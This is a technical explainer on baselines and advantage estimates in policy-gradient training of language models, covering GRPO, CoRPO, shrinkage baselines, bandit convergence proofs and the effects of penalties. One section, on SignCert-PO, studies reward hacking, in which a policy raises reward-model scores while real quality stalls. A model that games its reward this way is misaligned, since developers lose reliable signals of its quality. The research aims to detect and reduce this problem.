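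An average of a few rewards can be far from the expected reward. Suppose the policy draws four responses from A, B and C in the original proportions and uses the leave-one-out baseline. B's reward of 6 is above the expected reward of 5.7, so B should get a positive weight whenever it is drawn. But the other three responses average more than 6 about 16 percent of the time, which makes B's weight negative, and exactly 6 about 21 percent of the time, which makes it zero. B therefore gets a positive weight in only 63 percent of the cases where it is drawn.

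In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of error on 80 training prompts. They drew 128 responses to each prompt, treated the average reward as the true expected reward, and repeatedly picked groups of eight from those responses. The group mean was too low about half the time, which made every weight in the group too high. They argue that a baseline that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it commits the policy too strongly to ordinary responses.

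Drawing more responses per prompt reduces the error but costs computing time. According to Zeng and colleagues, even large industrial runs rarely use more than 32. They propose borrowing information from other prompts:

baseline = (1 − λ) × average of the other responses to this prompt + λ × average for the other prompts in the batch

The fraction λ depends on two variances. Let v be the average variance of rewards within a prompt, divided by m − 1, and let s be the variance of the expected reward from one prompt to another. With n prompts in the batch, the best fraction is:

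λ = ((n − 1) / n) × v / (s + v)

The baseline moves towards the batch average when a prompt's own average is noisy (large v), and stays close to the prompt's own average when prompts differ a lot in difficulty (large s). Neither average includes the response being scored, and λ comes from the other prompts, so the gradient estimate remains unbiased.

This *shrinkage baseline* also gives non-zero weights to groups whose answers all get the same reward. For example, if all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, the average reward on the other prompts is 0.5, and λ is 0.2, then the baseline is 0.1 and each answer gets a weight of −0.1.

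Zeng and colleagues compared six baselines by training a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with five random seeds per setting. With two, four and eight responses per problem, the shrinkage baseline reached 55.2, 57.3 and 58.9 percent accuracy, between 0.4 and 0.9 points above the next best. In separate runs on larger models and other tasks, it reduced gradient variance by 11 to 67 percent relative to leave-one-out, and relative gains in accuracy ranged from 2.3 to 15.2 percent. The evidence that a better estimate of the expected reward makes training less noisy is fairly strong, while the gains in accuracy are real but mostly modest.

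### A learned value that lags

A learned value can also be wrong because it is out of date. Suppose two outputs have rewards of 1 and 0.5, and each update adds the weight to the sampled output's logit. The outputs start equally likely, and the value starts at 0. After each draw, the value becomes the latest reward.

| Draw | Value before the draw | Weight | Gap between the logits | Probability of the better output |
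|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0 | +1 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Worse | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Worse | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Better | 0.5 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.88 |

Every switch from one output to the other widens the gap by 0.5. The gap grows without limit, so the policy ends up producing almost nothing but the better output. One objection to policy-gradient training is that a fixed difference in reward should not justify unlimited change, particularly when the reward only roughly measures what developers want.

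Making the value learn more slowly, by averaging over more draws, would stop it from jumping, but the gap would still grow. Let p be the probability of the better output. With a perfect value, which is 0.5 + 0.5p, the gap grows on average by p × (1 − p) per draw. The average growth is practically the same with the lagging value, because the latest reward equals the expected reward on average. In both cases growth slows as p approaches 1, and the gap eventually increases by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in the number of draws.

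The lag therefore adds noise but does not cause the collapse. Maximising expected reward means always choosing the better output, which a softmax policy can only approach by widening the gap between the outputs' logits forever. Training should do this if the reward is accurate.

A proposed alternative subtracts a separate estimate for each output. In the example, the better output gets a weight of +1 the first time it is sampled, the worse one gets +0.5, and every weight after that is 0. The gap stops growing at 0.5, and the better output's probability stops at 62 percent. But the subtracted number depends on which output the policy sampled, so it is not a valid baseline, and training no longer maximises expected reward. Developers who want a less extreme policy usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model or a bonus for entropy, which makes the new goal explicit.

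### Wrong answers that beat their group

A wrong answer can score above the group mean when rewards are graded, but not when they are only 0 or 1. Garg and colleagues, for example, trained a model to judge pairs of answers, one of them correct. The model rated each answer −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the reward depended on the gap between the two ratings. A confident correct judgement earned 1 and a hesitant one 0.5, while judgements that failed to favour the correct answer earned −1 or −2.

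In one example, the model rated the correct answer −1 and the wrong answer 1, which earned a reward of −1. The group mean was −1.125, so this mistaken judgement got a weight of +0.125. A group of eight judgements has this mean if, for instance, seven earn −1 and one earns −2, in which case none of them is correct. In a batch from early in a GRPO run, 18 percent of the samples were failures with a positive weight.

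Garg and colleagues' remedy, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), doesn't let the baseline fall below the lowest reward that counts as correct, which is 0 here:

baseline = the larger of 0 and the group mean

The mistaken judgement now gets −1 and a worse one −2. Once the group mean rises above 0, the method is the same as GRPO without division by the standard deviation, and a correct judgement is reinforced only if its reward is above the group mean.

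| Model trained on | Tested on | GRPO, average accuracy | CoRPO, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Code | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Code | 47.0 | 47.2 |

Models trained with CoRPO did worse on the kind of task they had trained on and slightly better on the other kind. Garg and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation, but one of the two gains is only 0.2 points. The higher baseline also reduces the weights of correct judgements in groups with many failures. In a group with a mean of −1, a confident correct judgement gets +1 instead of +2. The improvement in code-to-mathematics transfer may come from these smaller positive weights, from the absence of positive weights on failures, or from both.

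Whether the original sign was wrong is also debatable. A hesitant mistake gets a higher reward than a confident one, so a policy that makes only mistakes improves by that measure if it becomes more hesitant. On a prompt where the group mean is almost always below 0, CoRPO's baseline is practically constant, so the expected update is the same as with the group mean, apart from a factor of 8/7. On average, hesitant mistakes therefore still become more likely relative to confident ones. Developers who don't want this have to change the reward.

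### Errors in the reward model

A reward model can put a bad response above the baseline by overrating it, which also raises the baseline and lowers the weights of the other responses in the group. Suppose four responses deserve rewards of 5, 5, 6 and 7, and the baseline is their mean, 5.75. If the reward model gives the first one 9, the baseline rises to 6.75. The bad response gets a weight of +2.25, and the weight of the response that deserves 6 falls from +0.25 to −0.75.

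Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, start from the assumption that such sign errors often cause reward hacking, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls. They ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip a response's sign. A typical reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, its features, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. If only the coefficients of this sum can change, the smallest change that brings the advantage to zero has a size of:

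radius = |advantage| / distance between the response's features and the group's average features

A small radius means that a slightly different reward model could have given the advantage the opposite sign. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε / radius, where ε is the amount of reward-model error to guard against. This reverses the sign of any advantage whose radius is smaller than ε. With ε at 0.1, an advantage of +0.6 with a radius of 0.2 gets a weight of +0.3, while an advantage of +0.1 with a radius of 0.05 gets −0.1. The method sets ε for each batch so that a fixed fraction of the responses have their signs reversed, 40 percent in one experiment.

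Ono and colleagues used a larger model in place of human judges to measure quality, and trained a smaller reward model on its preferences. They then trained language models to summarise posts and follow instructions. In the most striking case, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with SignCert-PO wrote summaries that beat human-written ones 60 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent using the ordinary group mean and 47 percent using the best rival method. SignCert-PO came first in five of six settings, and in the sixth it scored 66 percent against a rival's 78. It helped most when the reward model had little training data. It failed to prevent a collapse in quality when the penalty for drifting from the original model was very weak.

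Sign errors became more common as training with the ordinary group mean went on, but they stayed much rarer with SignCert-PO. This fits the assumption that sign errors drive reward hacking but doesn't establish it. SignCert-PO also changes the sizes of the weights and keeps the policy closer to responses that the reward model can score reliably, and either could account for part of the improvement. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by the same win rate they report.

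### Mediocre outputs that attract probability

Some errors in the reward do no harm. Shang and colleagues classify errors by their effect on the true reward during training, and this effect depends on the policy as well as on the reward.

- Harmful errors include giving a bad output the highest reward. A middling reward for a bad output can also do harm if it is above the policy's average and the output is more common than the best one, because training may then stall on it.
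- Benign errors concern outputs that the policy almost never produces, or outputs whose mistaken reward is still below the initial average. Such outputs generally don't gain probability whatever their exact reward.
- Beneficial errors give a low reward to a mediocre output that is more common than the best one.

Beneficial errors are possible because an output's logit grows in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best output has probability 0.01 and reward 1, a mediocre one has probability 0.3 and reward 0.8, and many bad outputs with reward −1 share the remaining probability. The expected reward is −0.44. The best output's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, and the mediocre one's at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast. As a result, the mediocre output's probability rises and the probability of every other output falls, including the best.

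The baseline doesn't prevent this, because a mediocre output has a positive advantage until the expected reward passes 0.8. By the time the policy mostly samples the mediocre output, that output's advantage is close to 0 and the policy rarely samples anything better. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If the mediocre output had a reward of −1, only the best output would have a positive advantage, and the policy would converge to it without first favoring the mediocre one.

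The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and outputs that don't share parameters. Shang and colleagues also observed the effect in a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each response. They compared a reward of 0.5 for each satisfied constraint with a reward of 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

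In some cases with one easy and one hard constraint, however, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. All-or-nothing rewards work poorly when a model rarely satisfies both constraints, because in many groups every response earns 0 and so has a weight of 0.

Shang and colleagues also used the classification to evaluate reward models. The usual test counts how often a reward model ranks a worse response above a better one. They excluded these mistakes when the worse response still scored below the policy's average. Across four language models, each trained with 13 reward models, the revised score usually predicted better which reward model would produce the most improvement. But its correlation with the improvement was below 0.4, so it explains only a small part of how well a reward model works in training.

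## Whether a baseline helps by lowering variance or by changing the path of learning

Textbooks usually justify baselines by noise: the expected update stays the same but the sampled updates vary less, so learning needs fewer samples. Optimisation theory turns this into a guarantee about a single step, which Chung and colleagues write as:

expected improvement ≥ (α − Lα²/2) × (length of expected gradient)² − (Lα²/2) × variance

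Here α is the learning rate, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters change. In this guarantee, the baseline affects only the variance. But Chung and colleagues built an experiment in which two baselines with equal variance don't work equally well, so the guarantee doesn't fully explain a baseline's effect.

### Two baselines with equal variance

The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline, so it is symmetric around its lowest point. Setting the baseline 0.5 above the variance-minimising value therefore adds exactly as much variance as setting it 0.5 below.

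Chung and colleagues compared the two on a *bandit*, a one-step problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of a few *arms* and receives that arm's reward. (The policy with outputs A, B and C faces a problem of this kind.) Their bandit had three arms with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They trained the policy with *natural policy gradient*, a variant of REINFORCE that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. For a softmax with one logit per arm, only the sampled arm's logit has to move:

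change in the sampled arm's logit = learning rate × (reward − baseline) / probability of that arm

Dividing by the probability compensates for how rarely the policy picks some arms. On average, each arm's logit then moves in proportion to its reward minus the baseline, regardless of how often the policy picks it. With exact gradients, the gap to the best possible reward shrinks exponentially, while under ordinary policy gradient it shrinks roughly as 1/t after t updates. With sampled gradients, however, dividing by a small probability can make a single update enormous.

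Chung and colleagues ran each baseline 40 times from several starting points. In the hardest case, the policy began with a 0.6 percent chance of picking the best arm and an 88 percent chance of picking the worthless one.

| Baseline | Best arm starts at 0.6 percent | All arms start equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-minimising − 0.5 | Many runs settle on the wrong arm | Some runs settle on the wrong arm |
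| Variance-minimising | Some runs settle on the wrong arm | Works very well |
| Variance-minimising + 0.5 | Reliably finds the best arm | Finds the best arm, but rewards fluctuate more |
| Expected reward | Finds the best arm, but much more slowly | Works very well |

The lower baseline often failed from the hard starting point and the higher one did not, although their variance was the same. The baseline with the least variance also did worse than a noisier one. The differences were smaller from easier starting points and with small learning rates, where the noise in each update matters less.

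### The policy samples what it has just reinforced

A low baseline gives most draws a positive weight, which makes the updates committal, meaning that they reinforce the policy's recent choices. A high baseline gives most draws a negative weight, which pushes the policy away from its recent choices and towards the alternatives. Chung and colleagues call these updates *non-committal*. They can slow learning, but they make the policy less likely to get stuck.

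The variance of one update doesn't capture this difference because it is computed for a fixed policy. In on-policy training, when an update makes a poor arm more likely, the policy samples the other arms less often, so later updates have fewer chances to correct the mistake.

Whether the policy can escape depends on how fast this happens. Take two arms with rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of −1 and a learning rate of 1. Subtracting −1 amounts to training on rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline, so both arms always get a positive weight. Suppose the arms start equally likely and the policy keeps drawing the worse one. If a single parameter sets the gap between the two arms, the probability of the worse arm goes up like this:

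| Draws of the worse arm so far | Its probability, natural policy gradient | Its probability, ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.994 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1 − 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.99 |

The chance that the policy draws the worse arm every time is the product of all the probabilities in its column. For natural policy gradient, this product settles at about 0.41, so the policy has about a 41 percent chance of never trying the better arm, even in an infinitely long run. For ordinary policy gradient, the product is below 1 percent after 100 draws and keeps falling towards zero.

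Chung and colleagues prove that the natural version of policy gradient has a positive chance of failing forever with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed learning rate. In simulations with a baseline of −1, they ran 100 policies for 200 steps at each of three learning rates. The share of runs that ended on the worse arm rose from 5 to 14 to 22 percent as the learning rate increased, and the policies also settled sooner.

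They also show that if a separate policy chooses the arms and keeps trying all of them often enough, natural policy gradient with suitably corrected updates converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline. This is good evidence that the trouble with a low baseline comes from the link between updating and sampling.

### How the least noisy baseline can fail

With two arms and rewards of 1 and 0, Dayan's baseline equals one minus the probability of choosing the better arm. It reduces the variance to zero, including for natural policy gradient.

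Shifting this baseline up or down by the same amount again gives equal variance, but the guarantees can differ. If the shift is between −1 and +1, the policy converges to the better arm. If it is below −1, the policy has a positive chance of choosing the worse arm forever. For a shift of +1 or more, Chung and colleagues prove only that the policy gets arbitrarily close to the better arm at some point, and it may not stay there.

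With three arms, minimising the variance can itself lead the policy to settle on the wrong arm. Chung and colleagues prove this for the bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from equal probabilities. The variance-minimising baseline starts at 0.57, the average of the three rewards, so drawing the 0.7 arm makes that arm more likely. If the policy keeps drawing it, the baseline falls. This is because the baseline is an average that gives more weight to arms with longer scores, and a nearly certain arm has a score close to zero. As the 0.7 arm loses its weight, the baseline approaches 0.5, the mean of the other two rewards.

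The policy's expected reward starts at the same 0.57 but moves the other way:

| Probability of the 0.7 arm | Variance-minimising baseline | Weight of the 0.7 arm | Expected reward as baseline | Weight of the 0.7 arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.57 | +0.13 | 0.57 | +0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 | +0.19 | 0.68 | +0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.698 | +0.002 |

With the variance-minimising baseline, each further draw of the middle arm raises its logit by at least a fixed amount. The total probability of the other arms then shrinks exponentially, as in the two-armed example, so the policy has a positive chance of never drawing a different arm.

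Any fixed baseline between 0.7 and 1 prevents this. Only the best arm gets a positive weight, so every draw makes that arm more likely, and the policy converges to it with probability 1 despite the larger variance. Chung and colleagues conclude that a good baseline gives positive weights to good samples and negative weights to the rest, and they doubt that minimising variance is a sensible goal. However, placing a baseline between the best and second-best rewards requires already knowing roughly what they are.

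### Problems with many steps

The proofs for bandits don't extend easily to tasks in which an agent takes many actions in a row, so Chung and colleagues ran experiments on such tasks. One was a maze of four rooms on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent starts in one room, the two adjacent rooms contain goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room contains a goal worth 1. Rewards lose 1 percent of their value per step, but the farthest goal is still the best, worth about 0.87 compared with 0.54 and 0.27 for the other two.

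In one maze experiment, the agent learned by natural policy gradient with exact values for each action, and the variance-minimising baseline was shifted up or down at every position. Over 50 runs with each shift, the policy's entropy fell faster and the average reward was lower when the baseline was lower. With a shift of −1, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, the policy kept more entropy and earned more reward, though it did not fully converge to the best route.

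Ordinary policy gradient gave less consistent results. On a 5-by-5 grid with a near goal worth 0.8 and a far goal worth 1, higher constant baselines made agents more likely to learn the better route, while negative ones made them settle faster, sometimes on the wrong goal. But in the four-room maze, shifting the baseline up or down by the same amount made little difference. When Chung and colleagues scaled the shifts to the size of the updates, the higher baselines preserved more entropy, but the agents earned less. They say they don't fully understand the difference between the two methods. The baseline affected entropy in most of these experiments, but its effect on reward depended on whether the policy needed more exploration.

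### Why the expected reward prevents permanent failure

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2022) shows that natural policy gradient without a baseline has a nonzero chance of settling on an inferior arm when rewards are positive. With the expected reward as the baseline, it converges to the best arm with probability 1, and the average gap to the best reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

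Reduced variance does not adequately explain why a baseline helps, because the variance is unbounded with or without one. If the rewards are 1 and 0.5 and the better arm's probability has fallen to 0.001, that arm contributes 1²/0.001 = 1,000 to the expected squared size of the update without a baseline and about 0.5²/0.001 = 250 with one. Both numbers grow tenfold each time the probability falls by another factor of ten. The baseline does reduce the variance here, but not enough to satisfy the standard convergence proofs.

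Mei, Chung and colleagues look instead at the *aggressiveness* of an update, which is how fast the combined probability of all the other arms shrinks if the policy draws the same arm at every step. If it shrinks like 1/t, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, and the policy is certain to draw another arm eventually. If it shrinks noticeably faster, for example like 1/t², the sum stays finite and the policy may never draw another arm.

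Without a baseline, natural policy gradient is far over this boundary, because the repeated arm's logit rises by at least a fixed amount per draw and the other probabilities shrink exponentially. The expected reward slows the process down to exactly the boundary. As one arm takes over, the expected reward approaches that arm's own reward, so its weight approaches zero. For rewards between 0 and 1:

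reward of the arm − expected reward ≤ 1 − probability of the arm

An arm with probability 0.99 therefore has a weight of at most 0.01. Its logit grows only logarithmically in t, and the other arms keep a total probability of at least some constant divided by t.

This guarantees that the policy keeps trying other arms, but it still has to learn from them. Suppose the policy settled on the 0.7 arm for good. The expected reward would approach 0.7, so the best arm would have a weight of about +0.3 whenever the policy drew it, and its logit would tend to rise. Once the best arm was common enough, the expected reward would pass 0.7 and the 0.7 arm would get a negative weight. Mei, Chung and colleagues turn this into a proof by contradiction that the best arm's probability never falls to zero, even in the limit.

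If each arm's reward is fixed, the natural update provably never lowers the expected reward. It changes only the sampled arm's logit, so the other arms gain or lose probability in proportion to what they already have. When an above-average arm gains probability, it therefore takes it from a mix of arms whose average reward is lower than its own. An ordinary policy-gradient update can lower the expected reward, because the probability an above-average arm gains can come mostly from an even better arm.

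The theory requires more knowledge than a real training run has. It uses the true expected reward as the baseline, not an estimate from a few samples or a learned network. When rewards are noisy, the proof also needs a special learning rate:

learning rate = probability of the sampled arm × |its true advantage| / (8 × R²)

R is the largest possible size of a reward. This learning rate cancels the division by the probability, which keeps the actual steps bounded. The noise-free case, in which the learning rate can be constant, is therefore the clearest evidence that convergence doesn't require bounded variance. Mei, Chung and colleagues also extend that case to tasks with many states, as long as training can start in any of them and uses the exact value of every action.

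Convergence can also take a very long time. In one simulation with 20 arms, the best arm had an average reward of about 0.97, and the policy initially chose a rival arm, with an average of 0.95, with probability 0.88. The best arm's individual rewards were about 3 above or below its average. The policy stayed near the rival for about 8 million updates before it moved to the best arm.

### Ordinary policy gradient

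Ordinary policy gradient does not divide by the probability of the sampled output. As an output becomes nearly certain, its score shrinks towards zero, so updates become smaller even without a baseline. Chung and colleagues prove that with two arms and a suitably decreasing learning rate, the method converges to the better arm whatever the baseline. In their simulations, however, it could stay near the worse arm for a long time when the baseline was negative.

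The best-known demonstration of a baseline's practical value also uses ordinary policy gradient. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto compare policies trained with and without a baseline on ten-armed bandits, where the arms' average rewards vary around +4. The baseline is the average past reward. At the same learning rates, the policy with the baseline learns to pick the best arm much more often.

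If ten arms start equally likely and the learning rate is 0.1, a reward of 4 without a baseline raises the sampled arm's probability from 10 to about 14 percent, whether the arm is good or bad. With a baseline of 4, a reward of 5 raises that probability to about 11 percent, and a reward of 3 lowers it to about 9 percent.

This experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, because removing the baseline both increases the variance and makes the updates committal. It does show that a method can be guaranteed to converge eventually and still perform badly in the time available.

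Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, prove that ordinary policy gradient converges to the best arm without a baseline for any number of arms, if no two arms have the same average reward. The learning rate can stay constant if it is small enough, and the expected gap to the best reward shrinks like 1/t. Their proof relies on the score shrinking as the policy becomes more certain. This reduces the noise in the updates and keeps any arm's probability from falling faster than about 1/t, so the policy keeps trying every arm.

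In this theory a baseline improves only the constants, by reducing the maximum magnitude of the weights. If rewards lie between 3 and 5, subtracting 4 reduces that maximum from 5 to 1 and the bound on the noise by a factor of 25. The smaller bound allows a larger learning rate and faster progress, close to the textbook account.

A baseline didn't always help in their simulations. With ten arms and an initial probability of only 2 or 3 percent for the best arm, using the average past reward as the baseline did worse than using no baseline. Mei, Zhong and colleagues explain that the policy mostly drew an inferior arm, so the baseline settled near that arm's reward. If the inferior arm is worth 0.9 and the best one 1, a draw of the best arm then has a weight of about 0.1 instead of 1. This explanation is incomplete, because without a baseline each draw of the inferior arm also takes more probability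 from the best one, which on average cancels the benefit of the larger weight. The extra noise without a baseline may have helped some runs stop favoring the inferior arm, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Large learning rates

That theorem allows only tiny learning rates. For four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, the upper limit is about 0.00007. In *Small steps no more*, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove that ordinary policy gradient without a baseline converges to the best arm with any constant learning rate, again assuming no ties. However large the steps, the shrinking score prevents the policy from drawing one arm forever.

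An experiment tested this on the same four arms, with ten runs of a million updates at each of four learning rates. At rates of 1 and 10, every run quickly found the best arm. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best reward at the end, and at 1,000, three were. The successful runs got closer to the best reward at the higher rates. The theorem guarantees that the stuck runs will eventually recover but doesn't limit how long this takes, so a developer who can run only a fixed number of updates can't tell such a run from a permanent failure.

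Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, identifies a case in which large steps are especially harmful. One arm is the best, a second is worse by a small gap, and many others are worse by 1. At first, both good arms gain probability from the poor ones. The more probable of the two gains faster, so a small lead caused by noisy rewards grows. By the time the poor arms have negligible probability, one of the two good arms has nearly all of it. Lattimore writes that the method effectively "picks a winner" at random, so that arm may be the second-best one.

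Avoiding this requires a learning rate no larger than the square of the gap, up to a constant factor. For a gap of 0.01, that is on the order of 0.0001. With only two arms, a rate slightly below the gap itself is enough. The result is consistent with the convergence theorem because the number of arms in the example has to grow with the length of the run. In a second paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), Lattimore proves that sufficiently small learning rates also work for ordinary step-by-step updates, and calls the required size "disappointing".

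A baseline could not stop the policy from committing to one arm too early. Lattimore's analysis replaces the separate updates with a continuous process, which averages out the randomness in which arm the policy draws and keeps only the noise in the rewards. Subtracting the same number from every reward then has no effect, because the score averages to zero. Only a smaller learning rate or less noisy rewards would help.

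Language-model training is closer to ordinary than to natural policy gradient, since PPO, RLOO and GRPO all multiply weights by scores without dividing by the probability of the response. The proof that a policy trained without a baseline can fail forever therefore doesn't apply to them directly. The proofs that it always succeeds don't apply directly either, because most assume a separate logit for each output. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result for arbitrary learning rates to bandits in which the logits are weighted sums of shared features, but only if those features meet certain conditions.

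## Where probability goes when an output is pushed down

When a negative weight makes an output less likely, other outputs gain the probability it loses. For a sample with a weight of −1, REINFORCE changes the logits as follows, before multiplying by the learning rate:

change in the sampled output's logit = −(1 − its probability)

change in any other output's logit = + that output's own probability

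These are the scores from the three-output example with their signs reversed. To find the effect on an output's probability, subtract the average logit change from the output's own logit change and multiply by its current probability. (The average counts each output in proportion to its probability.) With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a small step has these effects per unit of learning rate:

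| Penalised output | Change in logits of A, B, C | Change in probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A, the most common | −0.5, +0.3, +0.2 | −0.19, +0.126, +0.064 |
| C, the rarest | +0.5, +0.3, −0.8 | +0.16, +0.036, −0.196 |

About 82 percent of the probability C loses goes to A, which is already the most likely output. If A and B shared the gain in proportion to their probabilities, A would get only 62.5 percent. The split is more lopsided because an output's probability affects both the change to its logit and the conversion of that change into probability.

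The rewards of A and B do not affect this split. Even if B were the best output and A the worst, a penalty on C would move more than four times as much probability to A as to B, because the split depends on the probabilities the model already assigns to them.

The two penalties also have opposite effects on the variety of outputs. Per unit of learning rate, penalizing A raises the policy's entropy by 0.12, and penalizing C lowers it by 0.16.

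### One formula, two conclusions

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive this redistribution for single tokens in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* to explain why a language model can improve by training only on its wrong answers. They contrast it with the update from a correct answer, which raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others, including those of tokens that could have led to a different correct answer. Many such updates concentrate the policy on the solutions it happened to find early.

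One of three useful properties credited to penalties is that the factor 1 − p protects tokens to which the model assigns high probability. A token with probability 0.99 in a wrong answer is often just ordinary grammar, and its logit falls by only 0.01. However, the factor also protects tokens that are mistakes if the model is confident in them.

When an output is pushed down, the alternatives also gain according to the model's prior knowledge. An entropy bonus, the usual way to preserve variety, instead favors outputs simply for being rare. In the three-output policy, it changes the logits by (−0.17, +0.05, +0.12), so the rarest output gains the most. This is a drawback in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, where most rare tokens are nonsense.

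The third property is that the updates stop once the model no longer produces wrong answers to a problem. GRPO also has this property, since it gives zero weight to every response in a group that is entirely correct.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same formula but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that penalties speed up an irreversible loss of variety. Each alternative gains probability in proportion to what it already has, so the dominant token gains the most and valid but less likely tokens gain almost nothing.

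Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Sampled Token* that penalizing the most likely token can flatten the distribution, while penalizing a lower-ranked one can sharpen it. They tracked the probabilities of the top-ranked tokens while training a Llama and a Qwen model on mathematics problems. Under GRPO, the models increasingly sampled the top-ranked tokens. Training only on correct answers strengthened this trend, and training only on wrong answers slowed but did not stop it.

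The proposed remedy, Candidate-aware Support Preservation (CaSP), strengthens a penalty only when the sampled token is the model's most probable token. It also spreads the reward for a correct token over several plausible alternatives. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, CaSP improved pass@1 by 17.6 percent and pass@256 by 4.1 percent over the original model. CaSP changes both the positive and negative updates, so these figures don't show how much the selective penalty contributes.

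The formula describes a single draw, and the average effect over many draws can be quite different. Suppose every output gets a weight of −1 whenever the policy draws it. The policy draws A more often than C. Penalties on A flatten the distribution, while penalties on B and C sharpen it, and on average these effects cancel exactly because the score averages to zero. The distribution therefore shifts on average only if some outputs are penalized more per draw than others.

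The same reasoning limits what the formula can explain about training only on failures. Subtracting a constant baseline of 1 from weights of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones gives weights of 0 and −1. With fresh samples, training only on failures therefore has the same expected update as training only on successes. Any difference between the two must come from the individual sampled updates or from departures from plain REINFORCE, such as taking several steps on each batch.

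### Probability or log-probability

The loss that Zhu and colleagues analyse contains the probability of the sampled token, where REINFORCE has its logarithm. This multiplies every change in the logits by that probability:

| | Log-probability (REINFORCE) | Probability (the analysed loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | −(1 − p) | −p × (1 − p) |
| Another token with probability q | +q | +p × q |
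| Penalty on C, change in logits of A, B, C | +0.5, +0.3, −0.8 | +0.10, +0.06, −0.16 |

For one token, the extra factor changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. Over a whole response, it gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigned high probability.

Scaling each penalty by the token's probability also counts probability twice, because likely tokens are already sampled more often. Equal penalties on all outputs then no longer cancel on average. In the three-output policy, they change the logits by an average of (−0.06, +0.024, +0.036), which flattens the distribution regardless of the outputs' quality.

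The loss used in the training runs, however, contained the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. On the first step after sampling, the gradient of that ratio equals the gradient of the log-probability, so the extra factor disappears. The protection for near-certain tokens and the proportional redistribution hold for both losses. The losses differ for rare tokens, which the analysed loss would barely penalise but the training loss penalises at almost full strength.

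### Penalties that never settle

A log-probability can't rise above 0, but it has no lower limit. As a rewarded output approaches certainty, the push on its logit, 1 − p, shrinks towards 0, whereas the push from a penalty grows towards its maximum as the output becomes rarer. The table shows the effect of repeatedly penalising C, with a learning rate of 1, whether or not the policy still produces it.

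| Penalties so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Log-probability of C | Next push on C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.6 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 | −2.7 | −0.93 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | −4.1 | −0.98 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.003 | −5.7 | −0.997 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | −9.2 | −0.9999 |

After three penalties, C has almost no probability left. The next two barely lower it further, but they move another 13 percentage points from B to A. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) makes the general point that ordinary training minimises a well-defined loss and has convergence guarantees, whereas many methods that push outputs down just reverse the sign of the learning rate.

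On-policy sampling limits the damage, because the policy has to draw C before a penalty can apply. After three penalties it draws C about once in 300 tries, and after five about once in 10,000. The average push per draw is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of C, so it shrinks to zero as p does. A trainer who reuses stored samples loses this safeguard, because a stored C can be penalized again without the policy drawing it again.

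The cap on probability ratios also limits how far a penalty can lower a token's probability in one batch. In the runs of Zhu and colleagues, the penalty stopped having any effect once the probability had fallen 20 percent below its value when the batch was drawn. The next batch starts from the new, lower value, so the cap slows a long decline but doesn't stop it.

The safeguard is somewhat weaker for language models. The policy may never repeat a particular wrong response, but it can keep producing new wrong responses that contain the same tokens. Training can then penalize those tokens in batch after batch, even when they also appear in correct answers.

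### The squeezing effect

B lost probability in the table although nobody penalised it. For small steps, there is a simple condition for when this happens. An output that isn't itself penalised gains probability only if:

its probability + the penalised output's probability > sum of all the squared probabilities

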